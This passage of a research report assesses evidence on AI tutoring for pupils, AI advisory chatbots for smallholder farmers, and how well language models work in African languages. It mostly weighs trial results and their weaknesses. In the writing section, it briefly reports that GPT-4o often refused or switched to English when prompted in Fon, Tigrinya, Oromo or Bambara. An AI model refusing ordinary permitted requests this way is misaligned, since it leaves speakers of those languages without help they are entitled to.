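The effects of unsupervised use may be closer to those of the standard chatbot than those of the guarded one. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that pupils use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. A village pupil with a phone and no teacher is likely to have the same free chatbots and nobody to discourage her from asking them for the answer.

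### The average of 17 results

A World Bank background paper by Alegria Burneo and three colleagues, *Can EdTech Close Learning Gaps?*, pools trials of AI tutoring. On average, 30 sessions raised scores by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to ahead of about 55. The average combines 17 estimates from six studies that tested very different things.

Ten of the 17 estimates come from the United States. Four concern a vocabulary program from a paper published in 2021, before ChatGPT. The other six concern a Saga Education program that began in 2018, in which pupils alternated between a human tutor and a computer. Only three estimates come from Africa, and they average 0.29, compared with about 0.10 for the other 14.

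The right figure for Africa may not be 0.29, because two of the three estimates come from the same Nigerian pupils, and one of those two, 0.31, is based partly on questions about AI. The World Bank also warns that published findings may overstate the average effect, because small pilots with impressive results are more likely to be published.

### What is a school year worth?

The World Bank also expresses the average as time spent in school. It assumes that pupils in low- and middle-income countries need at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling to gain one standard deviation:

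0.12 × 4.7 ≈ 0.56 years

A figure of 4.7 years implies that pupils gain about 0.21 standard deviations a year. According to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, the research behind the conversion gives a range of 0.15 to 0.21 for literacy, and the choice of rate makes a considerable difference:

| Result | Effect (standard deviations) | School years if pupils gain 0.21 a year | School years if pupils gain 0.15 a year |
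|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 estimates | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Nigeria, English only | 0.24 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Ghana, maths | 0.36 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

De Simone and colleagues report that the Nigerian programme was worth 1.5 to 2 years of schooling. Pupils attended about 13 hours of it on average. The estimate is so large mainly because pupils in many schools learn very little in a year, so even a small gain can equal years of schooling. It doesn't show that 13 hours with a chatbot can replace two years of English lessons.

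The conversion also doesn't account for anything the test didn't measure. A year at school includes science, history and other subjects, while Rori covers only maths. Gains may fade as well, and none of the African trials has yet reported whether they lasted.

Projecting the gains forward is even riskier. De Simone and colleagues estimate that each session added 0.031 standard deviations, and multiply this by 72 sessions to predict a gain of 2.2 standard deviations over a full school year. That would move an average pupil ahead of about 98 out of 100 classmates. The data stop at 12 sessions, so the prediction for 72 depends almost entirely on the assumption that pupils keep gaining as much from each one.

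### Was it the software or the extra time?

In Nigeria, only the pupils with the chatbot got extra supervised English, up to 18 hours of it. In Ghana, pupils used Rori during a study period that the others may not have spent on maths. Extra practice could therefore explain part of both gains. De Simone and colleagues doubt that extra time with teachers was the only cause, because tutoring in large groups usually has little effect. They suggest that future trials include pupils who get tutoring from a teacher without the technology.

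A trial in Sierra Leone deals with the problem better, because it used AI in normal lessons rather than adding hours. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) studied 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools. Half the classes used Google's Gemini for about two of their four weekly periods over eight weeks in late 2025. Its "Guided Learning" setting is meant to ask questions rather than give solutions. Teachers planned the lessons, introduced the topic, put pupils in pairs with a shared device, and led a discussion afterwards.

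Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Extra maths time can't explain the gain. The training can't either, because the teachers of the other classes received it too. But the Gemini classes had new devices, worked in pairs and followed a carefully structured lesson, any of which might have helped without AI. Each school also had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed faults, and ordinary schools would have to arrange this themselves. Google helped run the trial of its own product, though an outside firm wrote and scored the tests.

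The guarded chatbot in Türkiye produced no gain when the other pupils had equal practice time. One possible explanation is that those pupils already had good materials, with a textbook, their notes and exercises that matched the exam. AI may add more where ordinary lessons are weaker, which would be encouraging for schools with few qualified teachers. The Turkish trial was also much shorter, with only four sessions.

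Older software may work just as well as chatbots. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that used adaptive exercises, which get easier or harder depending on a pupil's answers. It raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations in four and a half months, before generative AI was available. Chatbots may mostly add convenience, since nobody has to write thousands of exercises in advance.

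Pupils who were already doing well gained the most in both Nigeria and Sierra Leone. The Sierra Leone estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who began one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for one who began one standard deviation below. Google's team suspects that weaker pupils gain less because they have less motivation and poorer reading and digital skills. A good teacher would notice these problems, so the pupils who most need a teacher seem to gain the least from AI.

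### Will pupils use a tutor?

Larger American trials published in 2026 found smaller effects, mainly because pupils barely used the AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Some used Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial lessons. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI.

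Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised. When pupils made a mistake in an exercise session, they messaged Khanmigo only 17% of the time. Most of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested questions. The sessions in Nigeria and Sierra Leone avoided this problem because the chatbot was the main activity and a teacher walked around to check that pupils used it.

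Primary pupils left to work alone used AI even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of a reading platform in which some pupils were left to use it alone and others sat with an adult whose job was to keep them engaged, not to teach. Nearly half of those left alone never used the platform, despite having time set aside for it. Sitting with an adult increased use by only one to four minutes a week.

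Better design might help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutoring with ordinary computer exercises. Pupils had the most promising results on a later test when they had to get several answers right in a row before moving on and the AI helped them along the way, though the gains were only marginally significant. More capable models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the quality of a reply only matters if the pupil asks for help.

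### Tools for teachers

AI can also help pupils indirectly, by improving or speeding up teachers' work. The World Bank reports that teachers in Sierra Leone preferred an AI assistant on WhatsApp to searching the web. They found its answers more accurate and relevant, and it used less mobile data. Such an assistant could be useful where many teachers start work with gaps in their subject knowledge. But the teachers' preference doesn't show that pupils learn more. Another study in Sierra Leone found that teachers needed support before they were comfortable with such tools.

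A field experiment in Brazil provides better evidence. Software marked pupils' essays and gave feedback, and teachers used the time they saved to discuss structure and argument with their classes. The pupils did better on a competitive college entrance exam. The study dates from 2021, so its software was much older than today's chatbots. The result also depends on how teachers used the time they saved, and a school that gave them more classes instead might not see the same gain.

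AI can also draft what a human tutor says. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) tested this with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Expert tutors checked every message before it went out, and approved 76% with no more than a tiny edit. Pupils tutored this way did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors alone. A tutor who mostly checks drafts might help more pupils at once, but this only works where there are expert tutors.

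### Could a class manage without a teacher?

None of these trials tested that in a poorer country. The World Bank concludes that AI tutoring works best as a complement to teachers. That is probably right, but proving it would require comparing the same software with and without a teacher, which the trials the Bank averaged did not do.

Rori came closest to working without a teacher, because the teachers in the room mainly dealt with technical problems. A school that can't find a maths teacher might manage with an assistant who knows little maths but can keep order and deal with phone problems. However, Rori's pupils also had their normal maths lessons, so the trial doesn't show how they would have done with the software alone.

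The World Bank also suggests that one teacher could oversee AI tutoring for a large group. Each teacher could then reach more pupils without being replaced. This is perhaps the most realistic way for AI to ease the shortage, but it is largely untested. The Nigerian sessions had about 30 pupils each, so they are weak evidence of how this would work in a class of 80.

Research on earlier technology gives little reason to expect much from devices alone. Giving pupils laptops or tablets without changing how they are taught rarely improves learning and sometimes worsens it, according to IIES's *EdTech boosts learning only when paired with strong pedagogy* (2025). It summarises a review, *Education Technology* (Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos, 2025), which concludes that results depend much more on how schools use a tool than on which one they buy.

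Some trials now under way should clarify the teacher's role. The World Bank lists one in Peru that gives some teachers a dashboard showing their pupils' progress with an AI tutor, and one in Uzbekistan that replaces a block of maths lessons with AI-based practice once a week. Until there is evidence from classes with no teacher, an education ministry with an unfilled maths post has good reason to try AI under an adult's supervision and to keep looking for a teacher.

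## Does AI give farmers useful advice?

AI probably gives farmers useful advice, but for most of them the benefit is likely to be small. In randomised trials, advice by phone or video has raised harvests by a few per cent. Most of the services in those trials sent standard messages or passed questions to human agronomists. An AI chatbot can answer a farmer's own question within seconds, but trials have not yet shown that using one increases harvests. Some AI services report much larger gains, but the comparisons they use probably overstate the effect.

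### How a spoken question becomes an answer

One of the most widely used services is FarmerChat, a free chatbot from Digital Green, a non-profit known for training farmers with videos. By February 2026 it had over a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026). Farmers can type, speak or send a photo. They ask mostly about pests, diseases, fertiliser, weather, livestock and prices, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*.

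FarmerChat was one of five services that the Gates Foundation supported in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, all built in much the same way. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, illustrate the process with a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya. The rains are late, so she phones and asks in Swahili when to plant. She hears a spoken answer five to eight seconds later. In between, the software goes through six steps:

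| Step | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Turns her recorded question into Swahili text | It mishears the name of a crop or pest |
| Translation | Turns the text into English | It picks the wrong meaning |
| Sorting | Identifies the crop as beans and requests a weather forecast | It leaves out data that matter, such as soil type |
| Retrieval | Finds planting advice in a library of vetted farming guides | It finds the wrong passage, or the library has nothing on her area |
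| Answering | Combines the passage and the forecast in a reply | The language model invents a detail |
| Translation and speech | Turns the reply into spoken Swahili | A date or dose changes on the way |

An early mistake can ruin the answer, because the later steps work only from the English text. One Hindi system turned "mushroom" into a similar-sounding word for mosquitoes, searched for the wrong thing and gave an irrelevant answer. Leading translation programs have also confused spellings of the Hindi word for paddy rice with a word for money.

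Even if each of the six steps worked 95% of the time, all six would work for only about 74% of questions (0.95⁶), assuming failures were unrelated. Newer models can listen and reply in speech directly, which removes some of the steps and could also shorten delays. Delays have been a serious problem. One of the five services cut its average delay from about four minutes to just under ten seconds.

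Developers add the search through vetted documents, called *retrieval-augmented generation*, because a language model's general knowledge may be wrong for a particular area. Most of the services used dozens of manuals from research institutes and ministries, which staff had to find and check by hand. The model can still misread a passage or add something false, and a wrong pesticide dose could ruin a crop or poison someone.

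The documents also can't supply facts that the farmer leaves out. The right amount of fertiliser depends on what she grew last year, what she has already applied and what she can afford. When agronomists rated several models' answers to written English questions, every model scored highly. As in medicine, the models do well when somebody asks them a clear question, so the weakest points are probably elsewhere in the process.

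### What do users say?

Most of the evidence on FarmerChat comes from surveys. For the *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), the research company 60 Decibels phoned 450 Kenyan users in mid-2025, chosen at random from Digital Green's records. Of these, 96% said their way of farming had improved because of the chatbot's advice, and 78% said their season had been "much better". But these farmers were unusual, in that just over half had been to university or a polytechnic and only 28% were women.

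Survey interviewers, who didn't know how the chatbot had replied, asked farmers what they had done after their last question. Two thirds said they had taken some action because of the reply. When 60 Decibels compared those actions with the chatbot's advice, only 49% matched at least partly. So only about a third of users had done something the chatbot recommended, and others credited it with changes it hadn't suggested.

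A randomised trial that ends in March 2027 should give a better answer. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a plan to follow 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, over two growing seasons. The researchers help farmers install FarmerChat in half of the villages, chosen at random. They also show a motivational video in half of the villages with the app and half of those without it, to see whether encouragement makes a difference.

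### Larger gains from weaker comparisons

Until then, the best guide is a mixture of older trials and less rigorous studies of AI tools. The table lists them from the strongest evidence to the weakest:

| Advice | Reported gain in yield | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and video services in Africa and India | about 4% | Farmers with and without the advice, in experiments |
| Ama Krushi, a phone service in India | 1.7% | Farmers assigned at random to get the service or not |
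| Fertiliser advice in Ethiopia, 25 test sites | 14–20% | Tailored advice with standard advice and usual practice |
| Fertiliser advice in Ethiopia, pilot farms | 38% | Pilot plots with local farmers' usual practice |
| Virtual Agronomist, an African chatbot | 40–90% | Users with neighbours who didn't use it |

The reported gains are larger where the comparisons are weaker, but the rows also measure different things. The two smallest figures average over everyone who was offered advice, including people who ignored it, while the others mostly describe plots where somebody followed it.

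The 4% comes from *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019), which pooled eight estimates from before generative AI. Services that included visits from a person did no better than those that worked only by phone. In a separate analysis of six text-message programmes in East Africa, messages raised a farmer's odds of buying a recommended product by 22%. If 10 farmers in 100 would have bought the product anyway, only about 12 would buy it after the messages.

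*Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) is the full study of those six programmes and covers 128,000 farmers. It found that repeating the messages increased their effect, but making the information more specific did not. This is a problem for AI services, whose main attraction is tailored advice. Even if tailoring doesn't persuade more farmers to follow the advice, it could still raise the harvests of those who do.

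Of the services tested in good trials, Ama Krushi is the most like a chatbot. It sends farmers in the state of Odisha weekly recorded messages and lets them record questions, which human agronomists answered within a few days. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 13,675 rice farmers in 2021 and 2022. Total harvests rose by 4.1%. In areas with too little rain, farmers with the service were 21% less likely to lose more than half their crop, but the service made no difference where rivers suddenly flooded. Satellite images support a gain in yields in the first year but not in the second. Two of the four researchers work for the organisation that developed the service.

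The World Bank puts Ama Krushi's benefits at 9 to 15 times its costs, and says such a service can cost as little as 15 cents per farmer a year. If both figures refer to the same costs, the average benefit is about $1.35 to $2.25 per farmer a year. That is an excellent return for a government, but a family would barely notice it. The service added AI only after the trial, so the trial shows what a phone service can do without AI.

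The Odisha trial also suggests that it may be hard to tell from the Kenyan FarmerChat trial whether farmers earn more. Profits vary so much from farm to farm that Cole and colleagues would have needed to survey about ten times as many farmers to measure the effect on profits precisely. The Kenyan trial will probably be more informative about what farmers know and do.

### Checking the 38% from Ethiopia

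The Ethiopian tool uses predictive AI to recommend how much fertiliser a site needs, based on data about soils, weather and past crop trials. Extension agents received the recommendations mostly through a bot on the messaging app Telegram and passed them on to wheat farmers. The World Bank credits the tool with a 38% increase in yields and calls this the clearest illustration of the difference between generic and farm-level advice. It cites *Empowering Smallholder Wheat Farmers with NextGen Agroadvisory in Ethiopia* by Mesfin, Liben and colleagues (2023), which doesn't contain the 38% figure.

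*NextGen Agroadvisory Boosts Ethiopian Wheat Yields by 38%* (2023), by the Alliance of Bioversity and CIAT, bases the 38% on field observations and farmers' assessments of pilot plots at field days. It compares the pilot plots with local farmers' practice and doesn't mention random assignment. The Alliance, which is part of the global network of agricultural research centres CGIAR, helped to develop the tool.

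The timing of that comparison probably made the advice look more effective than it was. Ethiopia had a severe fertiliser shortage in 2023, and Mesfin and colleagues report that many farmers applied too little or none. Only farmers who had fertiliser could follow the advice, so some of the 38% may come from having fertiliser rather than from knowing how much to use.

The gain of 14–20% is more credible. *Transforming Ethiopian agriculture* (Alliance of Bioversity and CIAT, 2024) reports that Ethiopia's national agricultural research institute tested the tool's recommendations against both standard advice and traditional practice at 25 sites. The Alliance calls these tests independent, but the institute helped develop the tool.

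By the pilot's own highest count, 8,316 of the 50,200 farmers who received the advice in 2023 adopted it, or about one in six. If those farmers gained 14–20% and the rest gained nothing, the average gain was about 2–3%. That is close to what the older randomised trials of phone services found, so the Ethiopian results may largely agree with those trials once farmers who didn't use the advice are included.

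### Why do Virtual Agronomist's users harvest so much more?

Virtual Agronomist is a chatbot from iSDA, an African farm-data organisation. It combines a language model with a map that estimates soil properties for every 30-metre square of the continent, so farmers don't need an expensive soil test, according to iSDA's *Executive Summary of Virtual Agronomist* (2025). The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that the chatbot has given advice on more than 350,000 plots in seven countries. Its users' yields were 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it.

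The difficulty is *selection bias*: farmers who sign up for advice may already be better farmers, or have more money for seed and fertiliser. The reported ratio mixes the two:

reported ratio = effect of the advice × (users' yield without the advice ÷ neighbours' yield)

Suppose users would have harvested 1.5 tonnes per hectare without the chatbot, while their neighbours harvest 1 tonne. If the advice adds 10%, users harvest 1.65 tonnes. The study would then report that users harvest 1.65 times as much as their neighbours, which is well within the range for Virtual Agronomist, even though most of that gap would exist without the chatbot.

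The World Bank acknowledges this bias. It also reports that users' profits were 2.7 to 4.7 times higher than before they had the tool, but good rain or higher crop prices could account for some of that increase. Large gains are at least possible, because African smallholders' maize yields are often only a quarter to a half of what they could be. But the available comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the chatbot. It would be much better to compare users with farmers who had signed up but were still waiting for access.

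### Recognising a diseased plant

Diagnosing a plant disease from a photo is a narrower task than answering an open question, and more like reading an X-ray. Nuru, an AI tool in an app from the American research project PlantVillage, does this for cassava, a root crop that many African families depend on. Justine Ong'ala, a farmer in western Kenya, used the app to identify cassava mosaic disease, according to Fast Company Middle East.

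In field tests in East Africa, Nuru identified symptoms correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40–58% for extension agents and 18–31% for farmers (Mrisho et al., 2020, *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model*). Checking six leaves per plant raised its accuracy to 74–88%. These results are good evidence that Nuru can recognise disease, but they don't show that it increases harvests. Cassava mosaic disease is caused by viruses and has no cure, so a farmer who gets the right diagnosis still has to pull up infected plants and find healthy cuttings to replace them.

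### Forecasting the monsoon

Indian farmers who rely on rain have to decide when to sow. If they sow after the first showers and the rain then stops, the seedlings may die. A farmer should wait if:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the rain will stop, *L* is the cost of sowing again and *C* is the cost of waiting. If sowing again costs $60 and waiting costs $15 in lost harvest, the farmer should wait whenever *p* is above 25%. If a forecast puts *p* at 60%, waiting saves $21 on average (0.6 × $60 − $15).

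In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers. Researchers had tested several models and combined the two best, one from Google and one from the European weather centre ECMWF, with India's historical rainfall records, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*. The forecasts correctly predicted an unusual weeks-long pause in the monsoon's progress.

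One good year could be luck, so tests on past seasons that the models were not trained on are better evidence. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that AI models could predict the monsoon's arrival weeks ahead in such tests. India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026, according to *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026).

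An accurate forecast helps only if farmers act on it. The Innovation Commission (2025), a group based at the University of Chicago, reviewed trials that tested whether they do. In one by Fiona Burlig and colleagues, farmers who learned that the season would be longer than they expected spent 34% more before harvest and planted more land. Those who learned it would be shorter cut back. Both responses are sensible, but they partly cancel out, so average spending alone could wrongly suggest that farmers had ignored the forecast.

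Other results are weaker. In Colombia, messages with forecasts and prices seemed to save farmers over $100 in labour, but the estimate is imprecise. Similar messages in the Indian state of Maharashtra didn't change what farmers did. Kulkarni (2026), in *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana*, reports a World Bank claim that AI forecasts saved small farmers in Telangana up to $560, but that is the best case and doesn't show what a typical farmer saved. Nobody has yet shown how much the 38 million farmers gained from the 2025 forecasts.

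### Who can use general advice?

Unlike a monsoon forecast, a chatbot may offer several suggestions and leave the user to choose. A trial with Kenyan businesses suggests that this can leave some people worse off. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small-business owners. Half, chosen at random, could consult a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the rest received a standard business guide.

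On average the chatbot made no difference, but businesses that had been doing well at the start improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did about 8% worse. This may be because the same suggestion can suit one business and hurt another. For example, a shop with healthy profits can afford to try a discount, but one that barely breaks even may lose money on every sale.

Farmers could face the same problem. Trying a new crop is riskier for a family that eats most of what it grows. AI tutoring also helped stronger pupils most in Nigeria and Sierra Leone. But farm chatbots that draw on vetted local guides should give less generic advice than a business adviser without such guides. There was also little sign that the East African text messages, which told farmers exactly what to buy, helped some groups more than others. Poorer farmers may therefore do better with one clear recommendation than with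 an open-ended conversation.

### When farmers can't afford to follow the advice

Many farmers understand the advice but can't act on it. Collis and colleagues report that in a survey of more than 800 users of the five services in Kenya and Bihar, half of those who hadn't followed the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies. A chatbot can help a little by asking what the farmer can afford and suggesting how best to use half a bag of fertiliser, but it can't provide the missing money or supplies.

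Credit solves only part of the problem, because borrowing adds risk. Suppose a farmer borrows $50 for fertiliser that adds $120 to her harvest in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which comes one year in four. On average she gains $40 a year (0.75 × $120 − $50). But in a drought she has a poor harvest and a $50 debt. A family with no savings may be right to refuse the fertiliser, even if the advice to use it is agronomically sound. Insurance that pays out in a drought would make the advice much safer to follow.

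Some services have started to combine advice with loans and insurance. In Ethiopia, the company Lersha offered the fertiliser recommendations, loans and insurance as a package, which reached 725 farmers in one region in 2023. The Alliance of Bioversity and CIAT calls this an early success, but doesn't compare harvests with and without the loans and insurance.

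## How much worse does AI work in African languages?

The best models now answer written questions almost as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English. Cheaper models are further behind, and models were much worse to begin with in smaller languages. In 2024, a leading model did only slightly better than guessing in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. Written tests also don't measure how well models handle speech, which matters most to people who can't read.

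### How researchers measure the gap

Researchers have people translate a set of questions, put the same questions to the same model in each language, and subtract the scores:

gap = score in English − score in the other language

Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024), in *IrokoBench*, hired professional translators to put 500 multiple-choice questions into 16 African languages. The questions cover elementary maths, geography, microeconomics, international law and general facts, and come from MMLU, a widely used American test. The translators also worked on 250 maths word problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored as follows:

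| Language | Multiple-choice questions | Gap to English (points) | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.4% | – | 84.0% |
| Swahili | 77.4% | 10.0 | 78.8% |
| Hausa | 67.2% | 20.2 | 64.8% |
| Yoruba | 61.2% | 26.2 | 62.0% |
| Luganda | 52.8% | 34.6 | 51.6% |
| Twi | 43.2% | 44.2 | 31.2% |
| Wolof | 37.8% | 49.6 | 28.0% |
| Ewe | 33.6% | 53.8 | 8.8% |

An average would hide most of the differences between African languages. GPT-4o's performance in Swahili was closer to its performance in English than to its performance in Hausa, and it did twice as well in Hausa as in Ewe.

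The multiple-choice scores also flatter the weakest languages. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing still gets about 25%. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

*k* = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

By this formula, GPT-4o could answer about 83% of the questions in English without guessing, 70% in Swahili and 11% in Ewe. The pattern is similar for the maths problems, where guessing rarely works. With 500 questions, each multiple-choice score has a margin of error of about four points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

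### The first large tests

IrokoBench has a third test, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across all three tests, GPT-4o averaged 87% in English, 78% in French and 59% in the African languages. The best model that anyone could download and run, Google's Gemma 2 27B, averaged 37% in the African languages.

The gap depended heavily on the subject. In microeconomics, GPT-4o scored 98% in English, 82% in Swahili and 19% in Wolof, which is worse than guessing. In elementary maths it scored 61% even in Wolof, probably because numbers look the same in every language.

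*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) is a much broader collection of tests. It now covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks, including spotting hate speech, summarising news and restoring missing accent marks. On a smaller set of tasks in 14 of the languages, GPT-4o scored more than 25 points lower than in English, and Gemma 2 27B more than 40 points lower. Small models trained for a single task often beat the general-purpose ones.

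### What do newer models score?

That was still true of grammar in June 2026. *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could analyse sentences, mostly from news articles, in nine African languages. For each word, the model had to name the part of speech, find the word it depends on, and name the relation between them, such as subject or object. The general-purpose models first saw five worked examples, while Stanza, a small program, learned from a larger set of analysed sentences in each language.

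| Model | Part of speech | Word it depends on | That word and the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza | 88.4% | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 73.0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

GPT-5.2 is a large improvement on GPT-4o, but the study has no English scores, so it can't show how much worse the models are in African languages. The models may also have struggled with the labels more than with the languages, since GPT-5.2 got only 16.5% of words fully right without worked examples, and five examples tripled that. In Kinyarwanda, two native speakers working separately agreed on the full analysis of just 76% of words.

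Gemini did relatively well in Wolof, one of GPT-4o's worst languages in IrokoBench, and badly in isiXhosa, one of GPT-4o's better ones. A language can evidently be hard for one task and easy for another. Labelling grammar is also different from what a farmer needs a chatbot to do, since a chatbot can give good advice about maize without being able to identify verbs.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) compares African languages with English, but with older models. Across seven tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 81 out of 100 in English and 67 in 14 African languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 80 and 67. For GPT-4.1, the gap was small in recognising what a user wants, such as to freeze a bank account (88% in English and 84% in the African languages), and large in maths (82% and 60%).

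Some of the English scores look wrong, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. On IrokoBench's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 87.4% in English and averaged 63.1% in these 14 languages, a gap of 24 points. The newer GPT-4.1 supposedly scored 71.4% and 60.2%, a gap of only 11 points. But a smaller gap is good news only if the African-language score has risen, and here both scores fell. Llama 4 scored 11% in English, less than half of what guessing would achieve. Most likely, the scoring software failed to recognise some correct answers.

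### How far has the gap narrowed since 2024?

For Swahili and Yoruba, it has narrowed a great deal. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores for current Claude models on translated MMLU questions, as a percentage of each model's English score. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* has the same figures for models from late 2024:

| Claude model | Swahili, late 2024 | Swahili, 2026 | Yoruba, late 2024 | Yoruba, 2026 |
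|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku (3.5, then 5.5) | 64.7% | 94.0% | 46.1% | 87.0% |
| Sonnet (3.5, then 5.5) | 83.9% | 96.9% | 64.9% | 93.6% |
| Fable 5.2 | – | 99.2% | – | 98.5% |

Sonnet's shortfall in Yoruba fell from 35% to 6%. Haiku, the smallest and cheapest of these models, still has a 13% shortfall. A service that can spend only a few cents on each user may well have to use a model like Haiku, so its users would get worse service in Yoruba than you would expect from the headline figure for Fable.

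The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable because they use different translations of MMLU. The newer models also ran at their highest effort setting, which may be too slow for a phone service that has to reply within seconds. Anthropic left out questions that the model didn't answer or that safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the total for any score. That is more than Fable's shortfall in either language, so the difference between 98.5% and 99.2% may not mean much. But none of this could explain an improvement as large as Sonnet's or Haiku's.

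Swahili and Yoruba are the only sub-Saharan languages in the tables. A system card is the document in which a company describes its tests of a new model. Anthropic's first card to compare English with *low-resource languages*, those with little digital text or recorded speech for training AI, was the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a score of 94.0% on a test that includes Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, but this is an average over 42 languages. If those three scored 20 points below the rest, the average would fall by only 1.4 points.

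There is good evidence that the best models have almost closed the gap for Swahili and Yoruba, but much less evidence for other languages. Models have probably made similar progress in Hausa, since GPT-4o did slightly better in Hausa than in Yoruba in 2024. They started out so much worse in Ewe and Wolof that their results in Yoruba are a poor guide to how well they work in those two languages now.

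### Writing and translation

Multiple-choice questions in Yoruba don't test whether a model can write Yoruba. As a simple test of writing, Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in many African languages and used software to check whether it replied in the same language. It did so reliably in Swahili, but it often refused or switched to English when the prompt was in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara. Some of these apparent failures may be errors by the software, since programs that identify languages also make more mistakes with small languages.

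A reply can be in the right language and still be poor, so people have to judge its quality. Experts judged the replies in the Rwandan test of medical questions, and most models did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, which suggests that they can write well in at least some African languages.

Translation is harder, because a model must understand one language and write in another. Researchers usually score a machine's translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters and words it shares with a person's. Azime and colleagues report scores for three older models, including GPT-4o. The best average for African languages was 46 in the easier direction and 32 in the harder one, compared with 66 and 57 for western, northern and southern European languages. These scores are useful for ranking systems but don't show how many translations are safe to use, because a translation that changes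 "two tablets" to "ten tablets" loses very few points.

Many services, such as the farm chatbots in Kenya and Bihar, translate questions into English first. Adelani and colleagues tested this with Meta's translation model NLLB-200. On the multiple-choice questions, translating first raised Gemma 2 27B's average from 40% to 49%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 60% to 54%. GPT-4o's score fell ten points in Swahili but rose ten in Ewe. Translating first therefore helps when a model is very weak in the language, but makes results worse if the model already handles the language better than the translator does. Developers who added a translation step for an older model may no longer need it.

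### Speech

Engineers measure speech recognition by the *word error rate*, which compares the software's transcript with a correct one:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a farmer asks, "Can I plant my beans this week?" and the software transcribes this as "Can I plant my beads week". One of the seven words is wrong and another is missing, so the error rate is 29%. The missing "this" does little harm, but "beads" could ruin the answer.

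Even a moderate error rate can be a serious problem. If the software gets one word in five wrong and the answer depends on three words, it will get all three right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), assuming errors are spread evenly. A good language model can sometimes infer from the rest of the sentence that the farmer meant "beans".

Error rates are hard to compare between languages. In Efik, spoken in Nigeria, the single word *emetem* means "you had cooked it". If speech recognition software gets one sound wrong, the word is wrong, whereas in English the same mistake might make only one of the four words wrong. Languages that pack a lot into each word, such as Swahili and isiXhosa, can therefore have higher error rates even when the software recognises their sounds equally well. In Yoruba, accents mark the tones that distinguish otherwise identical words. The error rate for the same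 recording depends on whether the researcher counts a missing accent as a mistake.

IrokoBench, AfroBench, AfriSUD and Anthropic's MMLU tests use written text. Fable's 99.2% in Swahili is therefore no evidence that a phone service will understand a Swahili speaker on a bad line. The carefully made recordings in the Rwandan study weren't much like real calls either. A fair test of a voice service would use ordinary callers, with their own accents and background noise, and count how many got a correct answer.

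### AI as a language tutor

AI could also teach African languages, which is a different skill from using them. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) tested small, freely available models as tutors for English speakers learning ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. It used GPT-5.2 to score the replies on four criteria: whether they followed the learner's request, taught thoroughly, were accurate about language and culture, and were clear.

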